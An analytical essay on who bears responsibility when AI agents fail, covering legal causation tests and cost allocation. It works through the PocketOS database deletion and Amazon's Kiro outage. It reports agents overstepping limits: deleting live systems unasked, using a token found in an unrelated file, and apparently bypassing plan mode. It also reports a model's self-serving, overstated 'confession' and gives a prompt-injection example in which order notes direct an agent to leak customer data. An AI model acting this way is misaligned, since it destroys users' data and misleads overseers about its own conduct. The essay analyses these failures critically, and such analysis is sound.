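# Who is responsible when an AI agent fails: the model, the orchestration layer, the host or the deployer

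## The parts of an agent and three meanings of responsibility

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. It can issue a refund, edit a file or delete a database, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. Businesses quickly adopted agents in 2024 and 2025, and a dispute arose over who is responsible when one destroys data, leaks secrets or misleads a customer. The dispute is hard to settle because a single company seldom builds the whole agent.

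An AI agent usually involves four parties. The model provider trains the language model and provides access to it. The maker of the orchestration layer writes the software that connects the model to the outside world. This software builds the prompts (the text the model receives), stores the memory, runs the tools and enforces limits. The host is the cloud company whose servers and databases the agent runs on or acts on. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and decides what it is allowed to access.

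One company can hold several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public sources to document 30 widely used agents. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent. The business-software firm HubSpot builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. Most developers in the Index that don't train their own models rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

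### One request, step by step

Imagine an online bookshop that uses an agent to tidy its records. An employee types a request to remove last week's duplicate orders.

The orchestration layer turns that sentence into a prompt. It adds the shop's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and whatever it has stored from earlier sessions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source orchestration layer. On every turn, OpenClaw adds text files to the prompt containing the agent's persona, its operating instructions and notes on its user. The agent can rewrite those files. The employee's sentence is therefore one line of a much longer prompt. The shop controls its instructions and the choice of tools, and the orchestration layer's maker controls how everything is combined into the prompt. The model provider receives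 the finished prompt and may know nothing else about the shop.

The model then produces a tool call, a request to do something such as run a command or query a database. The call consists of the name of a tool and a set of arguments, for example "delete orders" and a range of dates. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic. The model receives the tool's description and, later, the result, but never the code behind the tool. If the description says the tool removes selected orders but the code empties the whole table, the model cannot detect the mismatch from the prompt. Staufer and colleagues point out that a deployer such as the shop cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the company selling the agent platform cannot foresee every use its customers will find for it.

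Next, the orchestration layer executes the call or refuses to. It can check the command against a list of forbidden ones, or stop and ask the employee. Command-line coding agents in the Index ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents stop only for riskier steps such as payments. Two browser agents give the user no way to step in once a task has started. For web search and some code execution, however, Anthropic runs the tool on its own servers, so the model provider also executes the call. An investigator therefore has to establish who executed a command separately for each tool.

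The command reaches the bookshop's database together with an access token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on an account, within the token's permissions. The host checks that the token is valid and that its permissions cover the command, then runs the command. It doesn't need access to the employee's request or the text the model produced along the way. The deployer sets the permissions, at least where the host offers a choice. Shapira and colleagues note that an owner can, for instance, give an OpenClaw agent read-only access to a calendar, but in their own experiment they gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights.

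The operator of a website that an agent visits may know even less than a host does. Only seven of the 30 agents in the Index publish stable identifying details that a site can check, and six are designed to look like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Without a signature, the operator will find it much harder to prove afterwards which agent did what.

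The result of the deletion goes back into the prompt, and the loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Attackers can use this return path for prompt injection, in which they plant text in material the agent reads and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a bookshop customer might write in an order's delivery notes that the agent should email out the full customer list. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data unless the application's design enforces the difference.

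This fits badly with the way the software industry tracks flaws. Each CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, lists the product that contains the flaw. In the bookshop's case, the attacker wrote the text, the orchestration layer placed it in the prompt, the model followed it and the token allowed the export. Somebody has to decide whose product was flawed before writing the entry.

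*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) goes through a similar loop and assigns responsibility at each step. Under Burgess's "Downstream Principle", whoever receives something decides whether to act on it and is therefore responsible for acting. The model provider is responsible for responding to a prompt, the agent's integrator for carrying out the reply, the operator of a tool for allowing access, and the agent's owner for the whole. This identifies the points where someone could have refused. But the power to refuse is of little use without information that gives a reason to, and a host that receives a valid token and a permitted command has no such information. Burgess also expects that a search for a single culprit will more often end in a compromise among several.

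### Cause, repair and compensation

Some of the confusion arises because people switch between three meanings of "responsible" without noticing. The word can mean that someone caused the failure, has a duty to repair it, or owes compensation for it.

Suppose the bookshop's instructions were clear, but the model still requested the deletion of every order from last week. The error began in the model provider's product. The orchestration layer ran the bulk deletion without anyone's approval, and its maker's support contract with the shop requires it to fix unsafe defaults, so the maker has to ship an update. The shop owes refunds to the customers whose books never arrive, because they paid the shop. Each of the three kinds of responsibility therefore falls on a different party. Whether the shop can recover its loss from either supplier depends on its contracts with them.

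This split is an old one in ethics and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates backward-looking judgments about who was at fault from forward-looking judgments about what someone ought to do now. On compensation, the encyclopedia's *Causation in the Law* points out that causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, since the law often holds people responsible for harm that others caused. Finding one party responsible also doesn't clear the others, so a model provider can't show that it acted properly just by showing that a deployer was careless.

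### The but-for test

To decide what caused a harm, lawyers in the English-speaking world usually start with the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

In the bookshop case, the orders would have survived if the model had requested the right deletion, if the orchestration layer had paused for confirmation, if the shop had issued a token without the right to delete, or if the host had kept deleted data for a week. All four contributions pass the test, so it cannot rank them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cases like this, in which several factors are each necessary but only together sufficient, are ordinary in the law, and courts commonly hold each wrongdoer liable for the entire loss. Lawyers call this rule joint and several liability.

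The test also counts too many things as causes. The oxygen in the air over England, for example, was necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. The test can also miss real causes. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have done so, neither was necessary, so the test absurdly counts neither as a cause. Legal theorists have proposed a repair, the NESS test, under which a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm, even if another set would also have sufficed. Each fire then counts, as would each of two agents that ran the same faulty clean-up at once. But the NESS test does little to separate the four contributions in the ordinary bookshop case, because they all belong to the same sufficient set.

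Two further difficulties seem more serious for agents. The first is proving that a missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. In an American case about a drowned crewman, the defendant was at fault for the lack of a life preserver, and the court had to ask whether anyone would have thrown it in time. A missing confirmation box raises the same doubt, since the employee might have clicked "yes" without reading. The second difficulty is deciding what would replace the factor one removes. Without the faulty model, the agent would need another one. The orders would survive if the replacement were flawless, but perhaps not if it were the nearest competitor's model.

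Courts also require proximate cause, which excludes contributions too remote from the harm. Under one part of this doctrine, an earlier wrongdoer is not liable when another person later intervenes deliberately and causes the harm. Planting a prompt injection might count as such an intervention, but a model's tool call does not, because the intervening actor must be a responsible human.

### Many hands, and the cheapest precaution

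Political theorists met a similar problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the outcome. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands. Thompson proposes judging each person by what they contributed and how far they acted by choice, and rejects the two usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) goes further and argues that people have been too quick to find gaps in individual responsibility, mostly because of the method they used to look for it.

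The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996. She listed three more barriers to accountability: developers who treat bugs as unavoidable, people who blame the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) returned to the problem for machine learning. For agents, Staufer and colleagues describe "accountability diffusion", in which no single company bears clear responsibility. They base this on the structure of the market and on what companies publish, and did not test the agents or trace any failures. Their work shows where responsibility could become unclear, but only case histories can show how often this happens.

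Another approach is to place losses where they minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, regardless of blame. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a founding text of the economic analysis of law, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) suggest putting the costs of accidents on the party that "can most cheaply avoid them", known in the field as the cheapest cost avoider.

In an invented example, 2,000 shops use the same orchestration layer, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $40,000 to a mistaken deletion, so expected losses are $800,000 a year. The maker of the orchestration layer could add a confirmation step for $30,000. Each shop could narrow its own token for $100, or $200,000 across all of them. The model provider could retrain its model for $5 million. If every precaution worked equally well, the loss should fall on the maker of the orchestration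 layer, whose precaution is the cheapest. If only one shop used the product, narrowing its token for $100 would be cheapest, and the loss should fall on the shop. Who should bear the loss can therefore depend on the number of customers, even when the failure is identical.

In practice nobody has such figures. Calabresi and Melamed's fallback is to put the cost on whoever can most easily strike a bargain that gets the cheapest avoider to act. Among the four parties, this is often the maker of the orchestration layer, when it buys from the model provider and sells to the deployer. The shop's customers are badly placed to bargain because they deal only with the shop. Calabresi and Melamed treat efficiency as only one ground for placing a loss. They also consider how a society wants wealth distributed, and they leave room for other considerations of justice.

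### How cloud companies divided the duties

The duty to repair has a well-known precedent in cloud computing. Microsoft explains that a company running its own data centre did nearly all of the security work itself. Once the company rented servers, it and its supplier needed to know who would do what. Cloud companies therefore published the shared responsibility model, a table that assigns some security duties to the supplier and the rest to the customer.

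AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security between AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and its customers. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware and software that run its services, while the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning its own data, identities and settings.

How the provider and customer divide responsibility depends on the product. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine must update the operating system, secure the applications and configure the firewall. With a managed storage or database service, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer remains responsible for the data, the encryption options and the permissions. With a finished application, such as web-based email, the supplier does still more of the work. But in every arrangement, Microsoft holds the customer responsible for the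 customer's own data, endpoints (the devices that connect to the service), accounts and access management.

AI companies have since published tables of their own, but the boundary is still in dispute. In *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an April 2026 opinion piece in Security Boulevard, an executive at a security firm complains that AI vendors almost universally answered the firm's reports of flaws with "It's not our problem." The writer sells security and doesn't name the vendors or give a count, so the piece is better evidence that a dispute exists than of who is right.

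The cloud tables divide responsibility between two parties, but an agent can involve four. Under the division that AWS and Microsoft use, the customer is responsible for permissions, so the bookshop is responsible for its over-powerful token, even if the orchestration layer's installer asked for full access and the employee only clicked "accept".

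## The PocketOS database deletion: four companies and one command

In April 2026, a coding agent working on a routine task used one command to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software car rental businesses use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The incident was similar to the bookshop example. Anthropic provided the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anysphere provided the orchestration layer, its code editor Cursor. Railway hosted the database, and PocketOS was the deployer.

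The public record comes almost entirely from two of these four companies. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Cursor and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written about 30 hours after the deletion. Abdelwahab replied for Railway a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both writers reproduce the same command, but they disagree about whether Railway gave its customers a safer option.

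### What happened on 24 April

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* give the same date for the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, calls the Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on the 25th, the day of Crane's post.

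By Crane's account, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail did not match what a service expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the block of storage on Railway that holds a database's files.

It needed an access token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which its services appear. The agent then used curl, a standard command-line program for sending web requests, to contact Railway's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, an instruction called volumeDelete and the identifier of one volume. Nothing in it showed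 whether the volume served staging or production, the live version that customers use. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, and the volume's backups disappeared from view at the same time.

It is still unclear how a task in staging reached the production volume. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which predates the incident, has separate entries for a volume and a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. This suggests that one volume may serve several environments. If so, an agent that meant to clear staging storage could wipe production storage too. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, inferred that PocketOS had shared a volume in this way, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms it.

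The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the newest that Crane could recover, and he spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment system kept billing some newer clients who had no account in the restored database.

Railway then recovered the missing data. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got everything back. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates the announcement to the 27th. Time zones could explain the difference.

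### Where the two accounts conflict

Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, and that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. An account token reaches everything in the customer's account, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project or a single environment within it. OAuth lets an outside application act for a user within permissions the user has granted. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest of the four.

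If Abdelwahab's list is right, Crane was wrong to say that narrower tokens did not exist. But Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. He does not address whether a narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and he describes none limited to changing domains. PocketOS presumably wanted to manage domains in production, so a token confined to production might still have been able to delete the production volume.

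The dispute over backups is similar. Crane says that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab replies that, besides the backups customers can schedule, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set anything up. The deletion carried over to the records of the volume's backups, so the dashboard showed the backups as unavailable. Crane was right about what a customer could see and use that weekend, but the data still existed.

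Nobody told Crane so for more than a day. Leib reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and that Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The backups were restored about two days after the deletion, so Cooper may not count that exchange as connecting.

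Anthropic and Anysphere are largely missing from the record, although their products chose and ran the command. Leib asked both for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither article includes a reply. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery. Leib's article also mistakenly describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, which makes the host seem responsible for the agent as well.

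### Applying the but-for test

The result of the but-for test depends on which loss is being considered. The database was deleted on Friday afternoon, and PocketOS then worked without its recent data for about two days. The permanent loss that Crane feared never happened. The table shows the result for the deletion, except where a factor could only have affected the outage. None of the companies has published what a precaution would have cost, so the last column is a rough judgement.

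| Factor | Who could have removed it | Result without it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose deletion as the remedy for a login problem | Anthropic | No deletion | High, and retraining only lowers the odds |
| Cursor executed the command | Anysphere, or PocketOS through its settings | No deletion, if a person had read and refused the request | Low to build, but users face frequent interruptions |
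| The token sat in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | No deletion, unless the agent found another token | Minutes of work |
| The token covered the whole account | Railway by design, PocketOS by choice | Depends on the narrower token: one limited to domains would have prevented the deletion | Minutes for PocketOS, more for Railway |
| The API deleted at once, while the dashboard waited 48 hours | Railway | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion | Low, since the delay already existed |
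| The backups vanished from view with the volume | Railway, or PocketOS by keeping its own copy | A shorter outage | Low |
| Railway took two days to restore its off-site copy | Railway | A shorter outage | Staff on call at weekends |

The model's choice is the least disputed cause, since Crane and Abdelwahab both say nobody had asked for a deletion. It is less clear what anyone should have done about it. Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so a cheaper one would probably not have helped. One Hacker News commenter argued that a model can produce any sequence of text, however unlikely, so a destructive command will eventually get through unless something outside the model blocks it. Another objected that by this reasoning people should expect their ceilings to fall in, because molecules move at random. The objection is fair, since a small enough risk needs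 no further safeguard. But PocketOS had no figure for how often this model would delete something unasked, and a deployer who cannot estimate a risk has to limit the damage it could do.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that would damage a production environment. They did not stop this command, possibly because curl is harmless in most uses. The instruction to delete was inside the message curl sent, where a filter looking for known destructive commands could easily miss it. A person asked to approve the command would have been more likely to notice, but Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask.

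A Hacker News commenter also quotes a later post in which Crane says the agent was in plan mode, a Cursor setting that should limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. If Crane is right, the case against Cursor is much stronger, because the product ran a command that its own setting should have blocked. Crane adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug" in the enforcement of plan mode. But his post does not include the session log, which could settle the matter, and other Hacker News users doubted the claim.

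Critics of PocketOS pointed to the token. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane answered, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. This is a weak defence, because an agent that can use the command line can generally read whatever its user can read on that machine, so it can find a token in an ordinary file without being told about it. PocketOS would have been more careful if it had known that the token could delete databases. But even a token that only changed domains could have taken its clients' services offline, as a commenter on Hacker News noted.

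Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. An ordinary confirmation might not have stopped this agent, which had already gone looking for a token it lacked. Several commenters on Hacker News pointed out that an API exists so that programs can act without a person, and that an agent asked "are you sure?" may simply answer yes. One programmer described a two-step design in which the first request returns a one-time code and a list of everything that would be deleted, and only a second request with that code deletes anything. If the list had included the word "production", the agent would at least have seen it before going ahead. Amazon's cloud offers "deletion protection", which somebody has to switch off with a separate request before deleting. This helps most when the agent's token does not permit switching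 it off.

A delay is more certain to work, because it does not depend on how the agent would have answered or whether an employee would have read the warning. The delay also makes Railway the strongest candidate for the cheapest cost avoider in Calabresi and Melamed's sense, at least for the deletion. Railway had already built it for the dashboard and extended it to the API within days, and that one change protects all its customers. One drawback is that Railway has to store data that customers want deleted, and some of those customers may have a legal duty to erase personal data promptly.

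PocketOS could have cheaply limited the outage by keeping a nightly copy of its database with another company. That would have cut the gap in its bookings from three months to a day. Many commenters on Hacker News put the whole blame on PocketOS, partly because it had no such copy. They are right that it should have had one, but the lack of a copy only explains why the weekend went so badly, since the deletion would have happened anyway.

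### The agent's "confession"

Crane's post became famous for the list of faults the agent produced when he asked why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It concluded, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane treats this as the agent going on the record about which safety rules it had ignored.

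The text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question from Crane, who had just lost his database. As Live Science explains, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. An accusing question is therefore likely to produce an apology that accepts all the blame, whether or not it is accurate. Futurism, a technology news site, considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

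In its confession, the agent quoted a rule from its instructions, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of source code, and the rule's examples are ways of overwriting that history. Deleting a storage volume through a host's API is not a git command. The agent stretched the rule to cover it, reasoning that deleting a database is even worse. A person might well have drawn the same lesson, but the agent quoted no rule against deleting volumes. The confession therefore overstates how clearly the instructions had forbidden the deletion, and Crane repeats the overstatement when he says that Cursor's safeguards and his own project rules "failed simultaneously".

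Some Hacker News commenters dismissed the confession altogether because, they said, the model has no access to whatever produced its earlier output. That goes a little too far, since many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the model can consult that text when asked for an explanation if it is still in the conversation. Another commenter claimed that such explanations match independent analysis of the same behaviour more often than chance would predict, but offered no data.

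A third proposed putting the model in a fake environment, waiting until it does something destructive, changing whatever its explanation gives as the cause, and seeing whether the behaviour becomes rarer. This is an experimental version of the but-for test, and an explanation that passed it repeatedly would deserve some trust. Crane reports no such test, so his agent's explanation is best treated as a hypothesis.

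Even an accurate confession would have covered only part of the failure, because the agent could report its own steps but could not see the page on which PocketOS created the token or know why Railway's API lacked the dashboard's delay. Anyone who starts from the confession will tend to blame a single party. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and leaves out both the token and the recovery. The AI Incident Database does mention that the token was too broad.

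### What Railway changed, and what it conceded

By the following Tuesday, Railway had changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours and let the customer undo it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups and will review how customers choose a token's level of access. He recommends that agents use the tools Railway has built for them, including a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard started by Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data. The user signs in through the browser and chooses which projects the agent can access, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that with this arrangement "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

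A fixed set of tools narrows what an agent can do through the server that provides them, but the agent can still choose the wrong tool. It can also bypass the intended tools, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token on the disk and sent its own request. The 48-hour delay would limit the damage in that case.

Railway has since made it easier to repair mistakes. *Changelog #0306* (2026), from September, introduced commands that let people and agents restore a database to an earlier point in a separate service, without overwriting the original. The same update lets an agent reach the MCP server through the user's existing command-line login, which presumably means the agent again relies on a credential stored on the machine. Railway also lets users install its tools for Cursor, Claude Code and other coding agents with one line.

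Crane had also asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, tokens limited to a single kind of operation and a promised time for recovering lost data, but Abdelwahab's post announces none of these.

Tom's Hardware thought Railway's post appeared to admit some culpability. Abdelwahab concedes that the API deleted immediately with no way to undo it, that this was inconsistent with the rest of the product, and that the process for creating tokens steered customers towards too much access. But he never says Railway caused the loss, and he describes an agent that bypassed protections Railway had already built. In the statement Leib quotes, Cooper more bluntly blames a "rogue customer AI" that used a fully permissioned token to call a "legacy endpoint", an old entry point to the API that lacked the delay.

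Before the incident, Railway's guide listed deleting a volume as an ordinary API operation, although the word "legacy" suggests that customers should no longer have been using it. This counts against Railway, but PocketOS could have read the guide's warning that deletion was permanent. Cooper also says that the improvements he was discussing with Crane were already in development before the incident. If so, Railway knew that this part of its product needed work, though it did not necessarily expect a customer to lose a database.

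The repair is not an admission of legal fault either. In US federal courts, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. The claimant can use the repair to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Railway added the delay within four days, so it would find it hard to deny that the delay was feasible.

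The repair also doesn't settle who should pay for the weekend's losses. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but once the data was back he thanked Railway and proposed working together on its tools. Any claim by PocketOS would depend first on its suppliers' terms and, if European law applied, on whether that law entitles a business to compensation for lost data. The car rental businesses are in a different position because they had chosen PocketOS, and most of them had probably never heard of Railway.

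## The Kiro outage at Amazon: "user error" or an error by the agent

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon reportedly deleted a live system. PocketOS and its three suppliers could each blame another company, but in this case nearly every party was part of Amazon. Amazon makes the agent, Kiro, and sells it by subscription. Its cloud business, AWS, hosted the system, and AWS engineers had put Kiro to work on it. No customer and supplier were disputing who should pay, so the argument was only about the cause. Amazon blamed "user error" by one of its own engineers.

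### The two accounts

The Financial Times reported the outage on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder summarises the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one region of mainland China.

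According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need approval from a second person, which such changes normally require. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

The employee said "outages" because the newspaper also reported a second one, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first replied that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In a statement on its site, it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies can be true if the incident involved an internal system, but Amazon has not said what happened.

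Amazon says the December outage happened because someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions under which a person or program acts. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which Amazon calls "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It says the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence" because "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action."

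Amazon also stresses that the outage hit only one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. In its statement to CRN, reported in *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS instead described the region as one of two in mainland China, which makes the same outage sound larger. After the outage, AWS added safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access.

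In its statement, Amazon disputes the cause and the scale of the outage but does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. AWS called the event "brief", but the statement gives no alternative to the 13-hour figure. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon has a product to defend, so neither is an ideal source. AWS's internal postmortem might show what the engineer approved.

### Testing "user error, not AI"

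Amazon is right that people can do this kind of damage without AI. In February 2017, an authorised AWS engineer following an established procedure mistyped part of a command and removed far more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. That outage took thousands of websites offline, so it was much more serious than the loss of Cost Explorer in one region.

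The misconfigured role also passes the but-for test, assuming that a narrower role would have blocked the deletion. But Kiro's choice passes it too, because Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up despite the faulty role if the agent had picked a smaller repair. So Amazon's claim that the error was "not AI" doesn't follow from its evidence about permissions.

The role explains why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it chose to, since the same role presumably allowed many less drastic changes. A broad role can also exist for a long time without anything going wrong. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) discusses Lorin Hochstein's critique of Amazon's incident reviews, in which he observes that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. An explanation of the December outage therefore needs to cover both the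 broad role and whatever led it to cause a failure that day.

Amazon's phrase "user error" also leaves it unclear which user made the error. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise. If it asked here, and the request plainly mentioned deleting a live environment, the engineer who approved it made a serious mistake and "user error" is fair. If someone had switched the requests off, nobody reviewed this particular deletion, and the error was an earlier decision about how much to delegate. The phrase "without intervention" suggests that the requests were off. A third person may have set up the role, since the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and may not have known about them.

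Amazon blamed "user error" again in March, after several outages on its retail website. It said that only one had involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and attributed the outage to user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. The two explanations leave almost nothing that could count as an AI error, because Amazon faults the person who gave the agent permission when it acts and the person who followed its advice when it only advises.

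AWS's own guidance, *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, lists as a common mistake identifying only human error without adding training or automation that could prevent it. AWS avoided that mistake after both the 2017 outage and the Kiro outage. In 2017 it changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block removals that would go below a safe minimum, according to ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017). After the Kiro outage, the safeguards it named were mostly training staff and having them check each other's access. It did not announce a change to how Kiro chooses a repair or to what Kiro may delete.

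The Decoder thinks the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. That inference seems weak, because companies also add safeguards after human mistakes, as AWS did in 2017. Peer review would catch a dangerous plan from either a person or an agent, so adopting it reveals little about which of them Amazon privately blames.

### What a fair comparison would need

Amazon claims that a person could have caused the same outage. But to decide how much Kiro contributed, we would need to know how often a human engineer with the same role, working on the same problem, would delete the live environment.

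Suppose engineers would make such a deletion once in 10,000 repairs and Kiro ten times. Nine of every ten deletions by Kiro would then not have happened if engineers had done the work. If both rates were one in 10,000, with the same faulty role, replacing Kiro with an engineer would not have lowered the risk, and Amazon's word "coincidence" would be reasonable.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no counts, and such evidence would be hard to collect. If 10,000 repairs led to one deletion, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Even a company of Amazon's size might need years of records to detect a moderate difference.

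The comparison would also have to cover similar tasks, because Kiro would look safer than it is if engineers gave it the easy repairs and kept the delicate ones. Approval rules would have to match too. If people normally needed a colleague's consent for such a change and Kiro's operator did not, then "manual action" would have been subject to a check that did not apply to the agent. Researchers have run controlled comparisons of models and of the software around them, but Amazon's defence requires a comparison with its own staff.

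Public databases still have to name a cause without those figures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes both accounts, but its automatic classification lists "AI" as the main cause, with no more data to support that label than there is for Amazon's "user error".

### Whether a second signature would help

Mandatory peer review requires a second engineer to approve the agent's changes before they reach the live system. That might well have prevented the December outage, since a colleague who saw "delete and recreate" next to the name of a production environment would have had good reason to reject the change. Review also changes who is responsible, because an identifiable person will have approved the next bad change.

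*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that such signatures lose their meaning as agents produce more work. It distinguishes authority, the formal right to set a decision in motion, from capacity, the ability to understand the decision in the time available. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision is carried out but nobody had both authority and capacity. The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as releasing software or making a payment.

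Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which agents produce decisions, G, with the rate at which a person can properly check them, H. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a change and has six hours a day for reviewing, H is 18 changes a day. If agents submit 180 a day, the reviewer has two minutes for each, and will probably look at whether the automated tests passed and click "approve". Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. It looks the same as a careful review in the records, so an investigator who finds the signature after a failure may wrongly conclude that somebody had understood the change.

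They argue that more automated testing makes this worse, because each extra test gives the reviewer another passing result to rely on but no extra time to read the code. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, which may themselves rest on the agent's own report that it finished the work.

The paper has schematic examples but no data, and Romanchuk and Bondar say that their claim does not depend on measuring the point at which review breaks down. They also treat that point as a threshold beyond which checking stops working altogether, but a busy reviewer could still read the ten most dangerous changes carefully and skim the others. Their conclusion depends on the organisation requiring individual approval for every change. An organisation that required approval only before deletions in production might keep G well below H, provided its software could recognise a deletion. If a company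 sets the number of changes and the number of reviewers, somebody there has the authority and the information to prevent the overload.

Romanchuk and Bondar's proposed remedies come close to this last point. A company can limit the agents' output to what people can check, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the software decide and accept liability for the results. Each option has a drawback, and they think most companies end up in the responsibility vacuum because they would rather not choose.

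The December outage doesn't fit their model well. By the Financial Times account, there was no second approval, so an overworked reviewer wasn't the cause. The model is more useful as a warning about the repair. Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use of Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, and more use probably means more changes to review. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in October and January, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, although many belonged to managers who may never have reviewed code.

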